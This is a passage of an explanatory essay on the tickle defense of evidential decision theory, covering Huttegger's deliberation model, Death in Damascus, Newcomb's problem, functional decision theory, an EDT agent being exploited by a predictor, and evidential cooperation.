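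Huttegger removes this obstacle by changing an assumption that Skyrms shared with Eells and Jeffrey. In his model, the two probabilities keep moving toward each other as the agent reflects, even after her leaning has stopped changing. For the agent who was stuck at 1.4 points, the gap now keeps shrinking until smoking has the higher expected utility, so she ends up smoking regardless of where she started.

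Huttegger acknowledges that EDT and CDT can still conflict when the agent expects not to be fully effective, for example because she thinks she may decide one thing and do another. Deliberation can take a hidden influence into account only if it affects which option she leans toward. If the lesion sometimes makes people light a cigarette after they have decided not to, no amount of thinking beforehand will reveal that influence.

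Sobel found a different weakness. Even if Eells was right that the act stops being evidence, the agent may by then have settled on the wrong act. Sobel imagines being in a cinema, wanting popcorn, and being nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the word POPCORN flashes on the screen, too quickly for anyone to notice, when and only when there is some to buy. He thinks he is so suggestible that he will almost certainly go for popcorn only if the word has flashed. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn, so under EDT he leans toward going. This makes him more confident that there is popcorn, which makes him lean further. He ends up deciding to go when he should have stayed in his seat. By then, going may give him no new evidence, but only because he has already convinced himself that there is popcorn.

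Jeffrey tried to repair EDT by proposing that agents choose only ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if no alternative would look better to the agent on the supposition that she had finally decided on that act. In Sobel's example, going for popcorn is ratifiable but staying is not. If the moviegoer had decided to stay and then found himself walking to the lobby, he would take that as a sign that the word had flashed, so going would look better. By 1983 Jeffrey no longer thought that requiring ratifiability solved every problem of this kind.

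Khan tests Huttegger's model on another problem in which neither act is better in every case. In Death in Damascus, Tereza meets Death in Damascus and learns that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already predicted, very reliably, whether she will be there or in Aleppo, and he will go to the city he predicted. Surviving is worth 10 to her, and fleeing to Aleppo costs 1:

| | He goes to Damascus | He goes to Aleppo |
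|---|---|---|
| Tereza stays | 0 | 10 |
| Tereza flees | 9 | −1 |

If Tereza follows EDT without deliberating further, she stays, because she expects to die in either city and may as well save the cost of the journey. If she follows CDT, each option looks worse than the other as soon as she leans toward it. Under more sophisticated versions of CDT, she settles on fleeing with a probability slightly below one half.

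Suppose the prediction is 99 percent reliable. Tereza's probability that Death will be in Aleppo is then 0.01 if she stays and 0.99 if she flees. In Huttegger's model, these two numbers move toward each other as she deliberates. If they meet at m, staying scores 10m and fleeing scores 9 − 10m, so she stays if m is above 0.45 and flees if it is below. If both numbers move at the same speed, they meet at 0.5 and she stays. If the second falls faster and they meet at 0.3, she flees. Her choice therefore depends on exactly how deliberation removes the evidence, which neither EDT nor Huttegger's general idea specifies.

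Khan proves that this dependence comes from the payoffs in a wide range of problems with two acts and two states of the world. She also finds that EDT can't reach the same answer as the sophisticated causal theories in Death in Damascus without further, questionable assumptions. The details of deliberation don't matter in this way in the smoking lesion, because once the gap has closed, smoking is better by 1 however likely the agent thinks it is that they have the lesion.

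## What does the defense imply for Newcomb's problem, functional decision theory and cooperation?

If knowing her own mind allows an agent to smoke under EDT, the same knowledge may lead her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The predictor based its forecast on something about her. Once she knows what that was, her choice may give her no further evidence about the opaque box, and taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more. Eells accepted this result, and Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) lists him among the philosophers who defend taking both boxes.

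People who like EDT because it recommends taking one box have less reason to welcome the defense. *Decision Theory FAQ*, an online introduction last updated in 2013, describes a dilemma in which EDT loses in medical Newcomb problems if the tickle defense fails, and loses in Newcomb's problem, as CDT does, if the defense succeeds.

To escape the dilemma, an evidentialist needs the defense to work for a lesion and fail for a predictor. *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* mentions that the defense might do so because the predictor forecasts the agent's action rather than her inclination. The agent can notice a desire to smoke before she chooses. But if the predictor forecasts how her deliberation will end, she has nothing equivalent to notice, because she doesn't know the outcome until she finishes deliberating.

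### Early leanings and full simulations

This reply doesn't work for every predictor. Suppose the predictor looks only at which way people lean when they walk in, and fills the opaque box for those leaning toward taking it alone. Half of them lean each way, and 90 percent do what they were leaning toward. An agent who ignores her own leaning calculates an expected $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. If she notices that she arrived leaning toward one box, she knows the million is there, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000. If she arrived leaning the other way, the figures are $0 and $1,000. Under EDT she takes both boxes in either case, for the same reason that she smokes.

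Now suppose the predictor simulates her entire deliberation and is right 99 percent of the time, whichever way she was leaning at first. She again notices a leaning toward one box. The simulated agent had the same leaning but kept reasoning, and the predictor acted on the conclusion. The probability that the box is full is still 0.99 if she takes one box and 0.01 if she takes both. Her leaning doesn't screen off her choice from the box's contents, so under EDT she takes one box.

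Eells would answer that the agent can also observe the later stages of her deliberation, until she knows what she will do. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this metatickle defense as a way of pushing her probability of taking one box down to zero. EDT can't condition on an event with probability zero, so it ignores that option and she takes both boxes. But if she had been certain of taking one box, EDT would have ignored the option of taking both. Her certainty therefore doesn't show which choice was rational, even though it removes the evidence that her choice would otherwise provide.

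Self-knowledge also can't settle whether an agent is real or simulated. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, points out that when someone simulates an agent, she can't tell which of the two she is. If she could, the simulation would be useless as a prediction. Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely, and in either case cares only about how much the real agent wins. Taking both boxes causes the predictor to leave out the million if she is simulated, and gains her $1,000 if she is real. Even under CDT, taking one box is therefore better by $499,500 on average. Oesterheld makes the same point about CDT in a footnote to his paper.

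### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. They decide in separate rooms and can't influence each other. Under CDT the agent defects, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem in another form.

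Suppose the twin is an exact copy whose reasoning is deterministic. The agent examines herself and finds a strong wish to cooperate. She can infer that her copy has the same wish, but she still doesn't know whether either of them will act on it. Her copy will choose whatever she chooses, so her choice remains perfect evidence about the copy's choice, even though she knows all her desires.

In the original smoking lesion example, whatever makes some people with the urge smoke and others abstain has nothing to do with the lesion, so once the agent knows her urge, her choice is no further evidence about the lesion. This doesn't carry over to two copies with the same wish. Whatever inclines one to defect also inclines the other, so each copy's choice is still evidence about the other's.

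Oesterheld adds that the correlation exists only in the beliefs of someone who doesn't yet know what the copies will do. If an observer watched two copies face the same decision repeatedly and both always cooperated, the observer would find no correlation, because neither choice would vary. The agent's choice is evidence to her about her copy's choice because she hasn't finished working out what she will do.

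### A gene for taking two boxes

Oesterheld looked for the boundary between lesions and predictors in a 2015 LessWrong post, *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*. In the post's thought experiment, a study has found that most people who take both boxes have a certain gene, and that people who take one box don't have it. The predictor reads each person's DNA instead of simulating them, and puts the million in the opaque box only if the gene is absent.

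The post compares this with Yudkowsky's problem about a gene that causes both gum chewing and throat abscesses. Both problems have the same causal structure, with the extra $1,000 in place of the gum and the missing million in place of the abscess. Oesterheld expected most readers of the site to take one box, although many of them would chew the gum. He suggested that they were adding an assumption to the gum problem, perhaps that the gene works through a tickle.

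He developed this in the comments. People imagine that the gum gene produces a craving that someone who knows about the study could easily override, and that the gene couldn't affect what she thinks of CDT and EDT. Nobody knows how the two-boxing gene works, only that people who have it end up taking both boxes. It might make her more comfortable with causal decision theories, or change how she interprets the study.

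EDT's recommendation depends on what the gene does. If it gives people a craving for the sure $1,000, an agent who has noticed the craving can take both boxes. If it influences her conclusions about decision theory, her choice is still evidence about the gene even when she knows her desires.

It also matters who the study's subjects were. One commenter argued that if nearly all of them acted on impulse or hadn't heard of the results, their choices are weak evidence about someone who has thought the problem through, so that person can take both boxes. Oesterheld replied that the problem could stipulate that the subjects were in the reader's position and had themselves been told of an earlier study. Their choices would then be evidence about the reader's choice in much the same way as a simulation of the reader would be.

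Another commenter thought the right choice depended on how the predictor picked the gene. If it picked one at random, and the gene happened to correlate with taking both boxes, then people who reason alike can't change how many boxes are full, so they should take both. But if it looked for the most common gene among people who take both boxes, their shared decision affects which gene it finds, so they should take one. In the chewing gum problem, by contrast, nothing in nature looks for the genes of gum chewers in order to give them abscesses. Oesterheld objected that his predictor does look at the gene because of its connection with taking both boxes.

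The 2017 post *Did EDT get it right all along?* instead argues that the usual verdict on medical Newcomb problems is wrong, and that the equivalent of taking one box is correct in them too. Someone who accepts this doesn't need the tickle defense.

### Functional decision theory and the smoking lesion

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. In the notation used for CDT,

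EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | do(my decision procedure outputs the act)) × U(outcome)

A follower of CDT imagines changing her physical act, while a follower of FDT imagines that her reasoning reached a different conclusion and changes everything that depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither calculator affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one working calculator giving a different answer while the other still shows 7,336.

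A functional decision theorist takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the forecast depends on the output of her decision procedure, and she smokes in the smoking lesion problem because whether she gets cancer doesn't depend on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares need both results because causal decision theorists cite abstaining from smoking to argue that one-boxers are irrational. A theory that recommends both one-boxing and smoking avoids this objection.

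The smoking lesion no longer separates FDT from EDT if the tickle defense holds. What remains of the comparison depends on how far the defense extends:

| | Smoking lesion | Newcomb's problem with a full simulation | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT (ignoring the chance of being the simulation) | Smoke | Both boxes | Defect |
| EDT without self-knowledge | Abstain | One box | Cooperate |
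| EDT if deliberation removes all the evidence, as Eells held | Smoke | Both boxes | Defect |
| EDT if the agent knows her desires but not her final choice | Smoke | One box | Cooperate |
| FDT | Smoke | One box | Cooperate |

If Eells was right, Yudkowsky and Soares can still object that EDT doesn't get the million, but they make the same objection to CDT. If an agent's self-knowledge covers only its desires, EDT gives the same three answers as FDT.

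Yudkowsky and Soares concede that EDT can handle the smoking lesion with a tickle defense. To apply FDT to the problem, they have to suppose that the agent doesn't know whether she values smoking at $1,000 or at −$1. They agree with Eells that this is contrived, and they recommend that philosophers abandon the problem. They think other cases expose the weakness in EDT that the smoking lesion was meant to show.

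One involves a choice between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make the agent do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 medical check. Suppose she is almost certain that she will take the $1. Taking the $100 would then almost certainly mean that a ray had hit her, for a net loss of $900, so under EDT she takes the $1. Introspection doesn't help, because her inclination to take the $1 makes taking the $100 look like an accident. If she had started out expecting to take the $100, she would have taken it.

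Self-knowledge also doesn't help in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Once an agent sees the million, her choice gives no further evidence about whether it is there (seeing it screens off the choice), so EDT recommends taking both boxes. A predictor who foresees this leaves the million out. An agent who follows FDT would take one box even after seeing the million, so she nearly always finds it there.

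### Paying for good news

Benya Fallenstein's *Exploiting EDT* (2014) starts from the tickle defense. An AI system would know its own utility function, so the smoking lesion wouldn't mislead it. Fallenstein and Soares therefore looked for a counterexample to EDT that works even when the agent knows its utility function.

An AI that follows EDT has invested in a company. It thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal there, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can read the AI's source code, and is known to be honest, finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the AI would pay $100 million on request. The researcher emails the request only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. The email explains all this without revealing which is the case.

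Once the AI has received the email, paying means that there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while refusing means that there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. As in XOR blackmail, the termite letter case described earlier, the AI is paying for good news, and here we can calculate how much that costs. An AI that would pay gets the email 99.6 percent of the time, and its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million. An AI that would refuse gets the email only when there is a scandal, and its expected loss is 0.004 × $150 million, or $600,000.

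As with the termite letter, knowing its own desires doesn't help the AI. In a comment, Abram Demski tried applying the defense to the AI's final answer instead. If the AI recognizes that it is the kind of agent that pays, it already knows what the researcher predicted, so refusing would not be evidence of a scandal. It therefore refuses, which contradicts the assumption that it is the kind of agent that pays.

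Demski found this way out implausible because an AI that considers refusing will probably imagine that its argument was mistaken and that the researcher foresaw the refusal. He then considered an AI with a "chicken rule", which makes it act differently whenever it can prove what it will do. This rule prevents the AI from being sure in advance that it will pay, so it lacks the self-knowledge that the defense needs. It is still sure that the researcher predicted correctly, so it pays.

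An AI that sees the scheme coming would do better because, as Demski notes, it would block the researcher's calls and send the emails to its spam folder. Treutlein's point about simulation may also help. An AI that might be the researcher's simulation has to consider how its answer affects whether the email goes out, and refusing then seems to have much less of a downside.

### Cooperation with agents who are similar but not copies

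Evidential cooperation means cooperating because one's own choice is evidence that similar agents elsewhere make the same choice. Oesterheld's 2017 paper begins with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, who called this kind of reasoning superrationality. Twenty people who think alike each choose, without communicating, either to cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or to defect, which gives themselves $5. If everyone cooperates, each gets $38, and if everyone defects, each gets $5. A player always gets $5 more by defecting if the others' choices are held fixed.

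Under EDT, a player cooperates if her cooperation makes the others' cooperation sufficiently more likely. Nineteen others can give her $2 each, so if the probability that each of them cooperates rises by d, her expected gain is $38 × d. That exceeds $5 when d is above about 13 percentage points.

Oesterheld applies this to a universe, or multiverse, large enough to contain many agents who reason as we do but want different things. Someone who cares only about suffering may live where little suffering is left. She can reduce it by one more unit, or do 100 units of good by the standards of distant agents who value art and discovery. One of those agents may have the opposite opportunity. If the two reason alike, her helping is evidence that the other helps too. Oesterheld concludes that all such agents should maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's values. The Center on Long-Term Risk's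 *Overview* lists work on the idea up to 2025, though it is not currently one of the organization's research priorities.

These agents are not copies, so a player who knows her own motives might get less evidence about the others from her choice. Suppose that in the game with 20 players, cooperating raises the probability of each other player's cooperation by 30 points, but 20 of those points come from a generous temperament that the players tend to share. A player who notices her own generosity has already learned that the others are probably generous. Her choice to cooperate then adds only 10 points, which are worth $3.80 to her, so she keeps the $5. To that extent, the tickle defense counts against cooperating.

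It seems to matter much less in the case Oesterheld cares about. His distant partners want different things, so the correlation must come mainly from how they reason about compromise, not from shared desires. Oesterheld holds that the correlation between near copies stays strong as long as their differences don't affect their reasoning. *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell* (Gloor, 2017) likewise relies on the idea that similar reasoners in similar situations are unlikely to reach opposite conclusions.

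The agent might notice that she accepts the argument for compromise, infer that the others accept it too, and then decide not to help. But agents who reason like her can make the same decision, so her choosing not to help is evidence that they won't help either. Even a weak correlation can be enough to justify helping. If helping lowers her utility by 1 and a partner's help raises it by 100, helping has higher expected utility when the partner is more than one percentage point more likely to help given that she helps than given that she doesn't.

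Direct information about the other players is a greater threat to cooperation. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker whose predictions are almost always right tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. She now expects $2 from the one cooperator whatever she does, so cooperating leaves her with $2 and defecting with $7. If all the players hear such forecasts, they all defect and end up with less than if they had heard none. Oesterheld sums this up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power." He thinks this is why the argument has little application on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide.

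His remedy is for players to commit to cooperating before they hear the forecast. More generally, he favors decision theories that choose the policy that looked best before the information arrived. An agent could likewise settle on a policy before she examines her own motives. She would then no longer be following EDT as Eells defended it, because his defense depends on her using everything she knows about herself when she chooses.
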